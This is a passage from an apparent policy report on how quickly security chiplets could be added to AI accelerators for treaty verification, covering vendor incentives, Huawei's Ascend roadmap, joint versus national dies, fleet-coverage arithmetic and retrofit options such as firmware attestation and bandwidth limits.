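The first vendor to add a security chiplet could lose sales to customers' other options. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre products last quarter, 56% of the total, and several of them also design accelerators. If NVIDIA added a chiplet they disliked, they could shift some work to their own chips. Smaller cloud companies that rely on NVIDIA to help finance their equipment would have less power to object. A rule that applied to every vendor would remove most of this disadvantage, so a vendor might support a common requirement but refuse to act alone.

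### Access to export markets

Security hardware might be worth more to vendors if it helped them win permission to sell abroad. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule that extended US export controls in November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer than 100 Rubins.

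Data-centre operators would have to know how much computing each restricted customer can access. The government expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. A security chiplet could add signed evidence of how much computing a job used, though this would not show who owned the company that ran it. Google and Amazon, which rent out computing worldwide, could use such evidence directly, but they already have billing records, so the chiplet would be worth the trouble only if the government refused to rely on those.

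The rule would give vendors a stronger motive if it relaxed licensing for accelerators with approved security hardware. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so vendors could propose this. The Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying the location of exported chips, puts little pressure on vendors to add a new die, since firmware can handle much of the verification.

The Chinese market also gives NVIDIA little incentive to add new security hardware at present. NVIDIA shipped $2.4 billion of older Hopper products there last quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and it assumes no data-centre computing sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter. If asked to bear the cost of new hardware in return for access, NVIDIA could reply that it already sells everything it makes. Kress told investors that she expected performance to remain strong despite the new controls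 because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. The incentive would grow if supply caught up with demand before 2029.

### Confidential computing as a selling point

Vendors already market one kind of security hardware to customers who don't trust whoever runs the machine. NVIDIA and AMD both advertise such features for their newest GPUs. Google says its Private AI Compute service, which runs on TPUs, keeps users' data hidden even from Google. Amazon says its Nitro servers give its own staff no way into customers' machines.

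A security chiplet could support these promises. Confidential computing needs much the same keys and signed reports as a chiplet for verifying a treaty, and customers could inspect an open design as a treaty's auditors would. Kress says governments are among NVIDIA's buyers, and a government that wanted proof that its accelerators had no hidden functions might pay for an independent check.

The same promises limit what the die could do. If it could read the accelerator's memory, a vendor could no longer tell customers that nobody else saw their data. A side-link die that reported only firmware versions and total operations would be easier to reconcile with confidential computing, and it would also be the easiest to fit into the package. Vendors therefore have the most reason to accept this design, but it would leave a treaty partner dependent on the accelerator's own counters.

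## How would Huawei's timetable differ?

Huawei's accelerators are made in different factories and use different memory from American vendors' accelerators, and China is unlikely to accept a security die that only Americans designed. If Huawei decided in January 2027 to add a security chiplet and moved as fast as its rivals, its first product with one would be the Ascend 980, due in 2029. Slower manufacturing would probably delay that to 2030, and negotiations over whose die to use could delay it to 2031.

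### The Ascend line

In September 2025 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced four accelerators, according to Caixin Global (2025). The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Huawei has since brought some of these dates forward. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company split the 960 into two versions and brought the training version forward by three quarters. Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* gives the new dates.

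| Chip | Status or due date | Speed, H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Main product of 2025, still in production | 0.76 | 128 GB |
| 950PR | In mass production since early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | About 1 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | Not established | Not established |
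| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | About 2 | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | Not established | Not established |
| 990 | 2030 | Not established | Not established |

The 950 is newer than the 910C but slower in H100e. Part of the gap comes from how H100e is calculated. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Huawei also shrank each of the two compute dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm².

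Supply has lagged behind the roadmap. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The 950PR also reached customers with slightly less memory and bandwidth than Huawei had announced. On the Atlas 350 card, it has 112 gigabytes of memory running at 1.4 terabytes a second, according to TrendForce.

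### Who makes the parts

Huawei's 910C accelerator relied on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found compute dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company and stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on that memory took effect. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026.

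SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the 950's compute dies on a 7-nanometre-class process that fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which probably explains why Huawei made the 950's smaller.

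CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei also designs its own memory architecture. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a version with a control die connected to a stack of five directly bonded wafers, which Huawei will present at a conference in 2027. China has large, experienced packaging companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and US rules leave many of the machines for advanced bonding uncontrolled.

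### Huawei's output and the Horinger campus

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will be 950PRs, which probably use ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs built from the remaining foreign parts, and 320,000 will be 950DTs. Together they will provide about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Epoch AI made these estimates before Huawei brought the 960 forward, but Somala and Bye (2026) repeated the 25-fold gap with NVIDIA in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a week after the announcement.

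Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Its share of the compute installed in China is smaller, because Chinese companies also own many NVIDIA chips. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs, or about 690,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China. If that 10% is applied to Epoch AI's earlier world total of 15 million H100e, China would have 1.5 million, and the 910C alone would make up a little under half of it. The true share could differ a good deal, since the two counts end at different dates and the calculation leaves out 600,000 older 910Bs.

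Imports could lower Huawei's share quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million NVIDIA H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those GPUs would have no security chiplets, even if Huawei added them to Ascend. Huawei claims that Ascend already outsells NVIDIA in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures. Xu also said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports, so Ascend coverage would depend almost entirely on what happens in China.

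In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites from satellite images. They used the size and number of cooling units to work out how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales four months earlier to infer which chips were inside. They concluded that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so a treaty partner relying on satellite images would have a wide margin of error.

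Huawei is still adding chips that cannot carry a security chiplet. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building should bring Huawei's Horinger campus to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, and another building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s should open in February 2028. By then Huawei should have been selling the newer 960 for a year. Another site in Inner Mongolia already has about 123,000 H100e, possibly owned by ByteDance, and could reach 388,000 by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

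### What an extra die would cost Huawei

Memory limits Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei. A side-link security die needs no HBM and could use an older process, which would spare SMIC's best wafers. The main loss would be packages spoiled while attaching the die. If that happened to 0.5% of 1.5 million packages, Huawei would lose 7,500 packages, or about 4,400 H100e. Epoch AI already assumes a much higher failure rate, one in five packages, when it calculates how much stockpiled memory Huawei has used.

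Huawei would have a stronger reason to refuse security chiplets starting in about 2028, when Epoch AI expects the speed of each chip to become a tighter limit. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The first security chiplets could arrive just as Huawei is trying to fit as much computing silicon as possible into each package.

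An interlock would take up more of an Ascend's capacity than of an H100's. At the 75 operations per byte used earlier, encrypting the Ascend 950DT's memory traffic would need 300 trillion operations a second, about 30% of the chip's 8-bit speed, compared with 11% for the H100. Encrypting traffic between accelerators would take about 15% on the 950DT and 3% on the H100. Even with dedicated cipher circuits, Huawei would give up a larger share of its chip's capacity, which is already lower than the H100's.

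Huawei's interlock die could be smaller, however, because its slower chips move less data. The 950DT's memory traffic would need about 4 mm of die edge on each side of the interlock, compared with 22 mm for Rubin. This advantage would shrink by 2028, since the 970's planned memory would need more than 14 mm.

Huawei could also put an interlock in the memory's control die. It designs both the accelerator and the memory, so it would not have to persuade a separate memory company to take part. But direct bonding joins whole wafers before they are cut into dies, which would make it hard to discard a faulty control die. Auditors would have to take samples before bonding, or lose the stacked memory along with the samples.

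### The first Ascend generation Huawei could reach

The fast, middle and slow lead times for the other vendors were 18, 31 and 43 months. For Huawei, the estimates below add two months to joint package qualification and two to volume production, giving 22, 35 and 47 months. The four extra months are an assumption, made because SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines and has to print some layers in several passes, and because failed packages would make each test take longer. The table also assumes that the 970, 980 and 990 each begin shipping in November of their respective years, with another generation every November after that.

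| Decision date | Case | Same lead times as other vendors | With four more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Fast | 970, 2028 | 970, 2028 |
| | Middle | 980, 2029 | 990, 2030 |
| | Slow | 990, 2030 | 2031 product |
| January 2029 | Fast | 990, 2030 | 990, 2030 |
| | Middle | 2031 product | 2032 product |
| | Slow | 2032 product | 2033 product |

The fast case for January 2027 is unlikely because it needs a finished security die that China trusts and a spare port in the 970. If Huawei's last steps take four months longer, it has to settle the connections on the 970's compute die between July 2026 and January 2027, so it is probably too late to change that die.

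In the middle case, the security chiplet would miss the 980 by only one month, so a modest head start could bring the first covered Ascend forward by a year. The 980 would also be a better product for a first attempt, because Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in the 990. Huawei calls this technique LogicFolding and is trying it out first in phone chips. Adding an unfamiliar security die to the first Ascend built this way would carry much the same risk as adding one to NVIDIA's Feynman. If Huawei waited for the generation after the 990, the first covered Ascend would ship in 2031.

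Another risk is that Huawei tends to move its release dates earlier. If it brought the 980 forward by three quarters, as it did with the 960DT, the chip would ship in February 2029. A decision in January 2027 would then be too late for the 980, even if Huawei had the same lead times as the American vendors.

### The H20 dispute

China has already objected that an American accelerator might contain hidden controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20 on 31 July 2025, asked for supporting documents, and cited US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry location tracking. It also claimed that the technology to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature, but it published no evidence of a back door.

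The effect on sales is hard to isolate. NVIDIA sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in late July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but that quarter ended before the summons, and the US licence requirement introduced in April is enough to explain the lack of sales. China also had a commercial reason to be suspicious, because fewer H20 purchases by Chinese companies left more demand for Huawei's Ascend chips.

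Whatever its motives, China based its objection on proposals by American politicians and did not point to anything in the chip. A US-designed security die would invite the same accusation with more reason, since its purpose would be to report on its owner. American proposals to put tracking in exported chips therefore make a treaty die harder for China to accept, even one with no tracking function.

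### One joint die or two national dies

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think a detailed international review could settle most concerns about rival states adapting an existing design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, but that a sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new one. As precedents, they cite DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two US cryptographic standards that the National Security Agency is suspected of having deliberately weakened. If China refused a design with American origins, it would lose the six months that reuse was expected to save.

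The two governments could instead design one die together. Each side would have to justify its choices to the other, which would make it harder to hide a flaw. Alternatively, each could design and make its own die to a shared specification, and every accelerator would contain both, so neither government would need to trust the other's chip to report accurately. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all the traffic passes through both chips, and the device could lock if their outputs differed.

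The table compares the two approaches, starting from the 25-month path for a new die on an existing interface. The times for agreeing on what to build, for the slower joint design and for testing one national die against the other are assumptions with no direct precedent.

| Step | One joint die | Two national dies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree what to build | 6 months | 12 |
| Design the die or dies | 18 | 12 |
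| Factory and separate tests | 5 | 5 |
| Test the two dies together | None | 3 |
| Audit the finished silicon | 3 | 3 |
| Qualify the package and start volume production | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 43 |
| Total if the governments agreed in advance what to build | 34 | 31 |

The specification takes longer to write for two national dies because it has to be exact enough for teams who cannot see each other's circuits to produce matching results. Both sides would still audit the silicon, since a foreign die that could not falsify reports might leak data from the accelerator.

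A three-month difference is well within the error of these estimates. The more important difference is how much work could be done before a treaty existed. Engineers could draft a specification without committing either government, and each country could then start its own die at its own expense. A joint team would need political approval from the start, and probably changes to US export controls too. If the decision came in January 2027 with nothing prepared, Huawei's four extra months would put a joint die in the 990. Two national dies would be ready in December 2030, a month after the 990's assumed launch.

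Two dies would also take up twice the space and make the package harder to build. Huawei would need deliveries of an American die, and NVIDIA of a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the overhead from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost would not be fatal. But if the device locked whenever the dies' outputs disagreed, a fault in either die might stop the accelerator. For a side-link die that only signs reports, the treaty could treat a mismatch as grounds for an inspection and let the accelerator keep running.

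Both approaches require each country to have people inside the other's supply chain. Aarne and Petrie propose permanent observers at the factories, independent testing of every die, and detailed examination of a random sample, perhaps one in 1,000. That sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised die if someone slipped in 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if someone slipped in 3,000. At Huawei's 2026 volume, auditors would have to examine about 1,500 dies a year.

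Huawei might have its own reason to delay such inspections. Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, that 80,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026 will contain smuggled HBM. An American observer at the packaging plant could see whose memory was going into the packages. The governments might also have to negotiate an agreement that inspectors would ignore export-control violations before any die shipped.

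### Other Chinese makers

Companies other than Huawei account for about a fifth of China's own AI compute production. Cambricon is the most prominent, and Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production. They compete with Huawei for memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

If a treaty covered only Ascend, China's smaller chip companies could still sell uncovered accelerators to the same data centres. China could require the same national die in every company's accelerators, but each company would still have to add a port and qualify its own package. Huawei's date is therefore the earliest that a large part of China's new production could have security chiplets, and the smaller companies would probably take longer.

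## How quickly do new accelerators outweigh the ones already installed?

Once the first covered package ships, how fast coverage rises depends mostly on how fast the world's total compute is growing.

### The displacement formula

Let S be the world's installed compute, in H100e, on the day the first covered accelerator ships, and suppose it grows by a factor g each year. After t years the total is S × g^t. In the simplest case, every accelerator sold from that day on has a security chiplet and owners retire nothing, so the uncovered compute stays at S:

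uncovered share = S ÷ (S × g^t) = g^(−t)

Coverage is the remainder, 1 − g^(−t). Because S cancels out, the percentage does not depend on how large the fleet was at the start. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, it is 6.25 times its original size after two years, and the old chips make up 1/6.25 of it, or 16%. Solving for t gives the time needed to reach a chosen level, where ln is the natural logarithm:

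t = ln(1 ÷ uncovered share) ÷ ln g

| Yearly growth (g) | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

The old chips lose share only because the total grows. After three years of 2.5-fold growth, all of them would still be working.

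### Testing the formula on Ampere and Hopper

Each new generation of NVIDIA chips has displaced its predecessors much as covered chips would displace uncovered ones. Epoch AI has estimated NVIDIA's installed compute, by generation, up to the end of 2024. It divided NVIDIA's data-centre revenue among chip models in the proportions found in a sample of known AI data centres, converted the chips into 16-bit operations per second, and removed some as they aged. It estimated that total installed compute grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.2 to 2.5.

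The table compares that history with the formula. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, first appears in the second quarter of 2020, and Hopper in the first quarter of 2023.

| Time since the generation first appears | Ampere's share | Hopper's share | Formula, g = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 quarters | 24% | 17% | 34% |
| 1 year | 49% | 49% | 57% |
| 7 quarters | 73% | 77% | 77% |
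| 10 quarters | 87% | No data | 88% |

The formula overestimates the new chips' share in the first year but is close to the estimates after that. The early gap comes from the production ramp, which affected Ampere and Hopper differently. Ampere's compute barely changed between its first two quarters, while NVIDIA kept selling the older Volta chips, whose installed compute grew by about 40% in the year after Ampere appeared. Sales of old chips had mostly faded by the time Hopper arrived, but the fleet grew only 1.9-fold in Hopper's first year, probably because H100s were still scarce. It then doubled in the next nine months. With g = 1.9, the formula gives a share of 47% after one year, close to Hopper's actual 49%.

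The good match at seven and ten quarters mainly shows that late sales of old chips and retirements were small or offset each other. If NVIDIA had stopped selling old chips immediately and nobody had retired any, the formula would have been exact however much growth occurred. The shares are also estimates from a sample that captures only about 20% of the spending and concentrates on large data centres, which may buy new generations earlier than smaller ones do.

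Quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 allow a more recent test of the formula, using Blackwell. By the end of September 2024, just before Blackwell's first sales in the data, NVIDIA had sold about 3.5 million H100e since the start of 2022. A year later the total was 10.7 million, 3.1 times as much. The formula correctly puts the compute sold before Blackwell at 32% of the new total, but all non-Blackwell compute came to 46% because NVIDIA sold another 1.5 million H100e of Hopper chips during that year. Blackwell's share of the total rose from 11% at the end of 2024 to 29%, 42% and 54% at the end of the next three quarters, reaching 54% about four months later than the formula predicted.

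Hopper remained on sale through late 2025, three years after it first shipped, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Vendors could likewise keep selling accelerators without security chiplets for years unless a treaty or a law set a date by which they had to stop.

### Adding a ramp and retirements

Suppose covered chips rise steadily from none of the world's accelerator sales to all of them over one year. Uncovered sales continue during that year, so by the end of it the uncovered compute has grown from S to

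S × (g − 1) ÷ ln g

Adding the uncovered part of the year's sales to the starting fleet, S, gives 1.64 S of uncovered compute if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and 1.23 S if it grows 1.5-fold. Dividing by the total fleet, S × g^t, gives the uncovered share from the first anniversary onwards. At either growth rate, a one-year ramp delays coverage by slightly more than six months. Blackwell's delay was only four months because most of NVIDIA's sales switched within two quarters. A worldwide ramp would probably take longer, since the vendors would not all start together.

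Retiring older accelerators raises the share of compute that chiplets cover. Suppose owners retire a tenth of the remaining pre-chiplet compute each year, and sales do not change. After three years, 27% of the pre-chiplet compute is gone, which reduces the uncovered total and the world total by the same absolute amount.

| Yearly growth | Years after first covered shipment | Uncovered, basic formula | With a one-year ramp | With ramp and retirements |
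|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 40% | 65% | 64% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 44% | 55% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 30% | 37% | 31% |

Retirement makes little difference at the faster rate, because the pre-chiplet chips soon become a small part of the fleet whether or not they still work. At the slower rate, three years of retirements almost cancel the effect of the ramp.

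Petrie and Aarne estimate that displacing older chips would take 2.7 to 3.9 years, which is consistent with the faster growth rate. At that rate, with a one-year ramp and no retirements, coverage would reach about 86% after 2.7 years and 95% after 3.9. With 1.5-fold growth, coverage would be only 59% and 75% at those times.

These figures count chips when vendors deliver them. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips can take time to come online, and it allows three months for this in its history of NVIDIA's compute. Coverage of accelerators in use would therefore lag the table by about three months.

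### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about six-fold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. The average based on the January sales data was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that period includes the 2023 surge.

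The data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since the data end before NVIDIA recorded any Rubin revenue. Rubin has since begun selling in volume, and Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

The 2.5-fold figure is the growth rate of sales, but the displacement formula uses the growth rate of total compute. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, total compute ends up growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's November estimate that 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year is consistent with this. The two rates differ when sales growth slows. A fleet growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year adds compute at an annual rate equal to 92% of its current size (ln 2.5 = 0.92). If sales then stayed flat from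 the day the first covered chip shipped, total compute would be 1.92 times its starting size after one year, 2.83 times after two and 3.75 times after three. Ignoring the ramp, the uncovered share would be 52%, 35% and 27%. Coverage after three years would be nearly the same as if total compute had grown steadily at 1.5-fold a year.

### What could slow it down

Demand is unlikely to be the first limit on growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that demand still exceeds supply. Power, memory and money look more likely to slow growth, and each could do so before 2029, when the first covered chips might ship.

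**Power.** In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips, which totalled more than 15 million H100e, would draw over 10 gigawatts. A data centre usually needs about twice the power of its chips, to run servers and cooling as well. Growing 2.5-fold in a year from 15 million H100e means adding 22.5 million. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it uses about 475 watts per H100e, compared with 700 for an H100. At the B200's efficiency, the new chips would need about 11 gigawatts, or 21 including the rest of the data centre. Two years later, the same growth rate would add about 141 million H100e in a year, which would need about 134 gigawatts at the same efficiency, including the rest of the data centre. Chips will become more efficient, but at this growth rate the world's power needs would keep multiplying unless efficiency improved very quickly.

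Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not logic dies, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the three big HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had already sold most of their 2026 supply. A shortage of their memory would slow most of the market at once.

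In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings to keep building. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that building faster would take dramatic economic changes.

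Even keeping the present pace of compute growth would be expensive. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 costs about $25,000 and a B200, which arrived two years later, costs about $37,000. The cost of one H100e therefore fell from $25,000 to roughly $14,600, or about 23% a year. If it keeps falling at that rate, sustaining 2.5-fold growth in compute would require chip spending to nearly double each year, reaching about 3.7 times its current level after two years. Rubin could make this easier if its price has risen much less than its speed, but similar gains would have to follow every couple of years.

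Slower growth in compute delays coverage because new chips make up a smaller share of the total. The treaty itself might slow growth. If governments agreed to hold the world's total compute constant and allowed covered chips only as replacements for the tenth of old compute retired each year, 73% of the total would still be uncovered after three years. Negotiators who wanted both a cap on compute and high coverage would have to persuade owners to replace working chips early.

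A slowdown before the first covered shipment would leave fewer uncovered chips in the world when covered sales began, but the percentages in the formula would stay the same for a given later growth rate.

### How long accelerators stay in service

Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five to six years in their accounts, but an accelerator's working life can be longer or shorter. An owner can keep using one after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it early and record the loss. Coverage depends on the working life, which ends when the accelerator breaks beyond repair or nobody wants to run it.

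Epoch AI estimates that accelerators typically last three to six years, though failure data allow for a wider range. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 NVIDIA Titan GPUs over six years and found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) counted 268 GPU-related failures over 54 days while training Llama 3.1, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure every nine years for each GPU. Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on lifespan, because a GPU that fails can often return to work after a restart or repair.

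Epoch AI's history of NVIDIA's compute uses an average life of five years, the middle of this range, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Changing the average to three or nine years left the estimated growth rate at 2.3-fold and moved the total only from 3 to 4 billion trillion operations per second, because few chips in a fast-growing fleet are old enough to fail. If the fleet has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a five-year average life means that about 4% of the pre-chiplet compute would stop working in the first year after covered shipments begin, 12% within two years, 27% within three and about 70% within five. The three-year figure matches the loss of a tenth a year used in the table above.

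Owners may also retire accelerators that still work, but they will keep a chip running while its income exceeds the cost of its electricity and space. An accelerator that is too slow to train the largest models can still earn money from inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. Smaller models need fewer chips working together, so the slower links between older chips matter less. Recent prices suggest that older chips can stay profitable for a long time. The Economist reports that the rent for an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since the previous November because customers could not get newer chips. Long-term contracts also keep chips in place. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power this way, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

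A power shortage could shorten accelerators' working lives. Replacing H100s with B200s gives about 47% more 8-bit performance for the same electricity, before counting any savings elsewhere in the data centre. An operator who had run out of power but could buy new chips would have a reason to remove old ones that still worked. If the new chips carried security chiplets, coverage would rise even while total compute grew slowly. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, and in 2026 operators are short of chips as well as power, so they have less reason to replace working ones.

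A chip that leaves one data centre may also reappear in another. Epoch AI assumes that if the average GPU is resold after three years, second-hand chips account for less than a twelfth of NVIDIA's total compute, because the fleet grows 2.3-fold a year, or about twelve-fold in three years. The displacement formula gives a small percentage for the same reason. However, unless inspectors saw an old accelerator destroyed, a treaty partner would have to assume that someone could still use it.

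## What can cover the chips that are already installed?

Nobody can add a security chiplet to an accelerator that has already left the factory. The packaging plant joins the dies to thousands of tiny contacts on the interposer, fills the gaps beneath the dies with resin that hardens, and fits a lid. The interposer has no spare contacts or wiring for another die, because the vendor fixed the wiring before manufacture. The compute die probably has no port for one either. Heating the package to loosen its joints would also risk ruining memory and logic worth thousands of dollars.

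A retrofit therefore has to use circuits already inside the package or work from outside it. An outside device can monitor only the traffic that leaves the package for other GPUs or the host. The much heavier memory traffic stays inside.

### Firmware and existing keys

Firmware is the quickest thing to change because a vendor can send an update over the network. NVIDIA took about ten weeks to produce the A800 by restricting a finished die. A modest update, such as one that keeps a signed log of each start-up, might take three to six months with testing, though that range is an assumption. The owner could refuse the update and keep the machine offline. The vendor that writes the firmware answers to one of the two governments, so the other would want to inspect the code.

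Software can also use the keys that NVIDIA put into its recent GPUs at the factory. The most developed example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre operators. An open-source program on each server collects readings on use, power, temperature and errors, and cannot change the server's settings. NVIDIA says that for integrity checks, the program asks the GPU for measurements of its configuration, signed using the GPU's on-device certificate. NVIDIA's attestation service compares these measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. The integrity checks work on Blackwell and Rubin. On Hopper, the H100's generation, the service offers only monitoring.

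A passed attestation check shows a treaty partner that a genuine GPU with approved firmware responded that day. It doesn't show what the GPU computed before or after. NVIDIA describes signatures for the integrity measurements but not for the usage and power readings, so a state that controlled the server could presumably falsify those readings. NVIDIA also supplies the chip, the key, the expected values and the service that decides whether the GPU passes. China, which alleged that the company's H20 chip contains hidden controls, would have to trust NVIDIA at every step.

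NVIDIA first presented the service as opt-in and customer-installed. In early November 2026 it began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which added that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their products in US government audits. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

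NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If all 100,000 were Blackwells, they would provide about 250,000 H100e, less than 2% of the 15 million that vendors had sold by the start of 2026. The new rule will increase the number of GPUs covered, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say how the location audits would work. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties. The rule does not apply to large American cloud companies, which are NVIDIA's biggest customers.

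### Hardware around the chip

A network card connects a server to the rest of the data centre. If both governments vetted the card, it could log or limit the traffic between servers. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider limiting traffic especially promising. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very narrow connection to everything else. That connection could carry the text that a trained model produces, but it would be too narrow for the updates that chips exchange during training. They expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

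A limit of one megabyte a second on the data leaving a group of 128 chips could greatly slow training across several groups without disturbing text generation. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, the group sends out about half a megabyte a second, which is within the limit. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups means sending updates of about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. At one megabyte a second, each update would take more than two days. Even if the updates were compressed 100-fold, each would take 33 minutes, and 10,000 of them would take more than seven months.

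The group could still train a model on its own. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations. At peak 8-bit speed, 128 H100s would need about 12.5 years to reach that limit, but 128 Rubins would need about 17 months. Negotiators would have to base the size of a group on its computing power, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had added a cable.

The server's management module is a small computer that switches the server on and off, updates its firmware and reads its sensors. A replacement module built around ASPEED's AST2700, a management chip that includes Caliptra, could sign a record of the server's start-up code and list the accelerators it detects. Some servers have a plug-in module that technicians could swap. On others the chip is soldered to the main board, so the owner would have to replace the whole board. The module would depend on sensors that the owner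 could tamper with, and it could not monitor the arithmetic inside the GPU.

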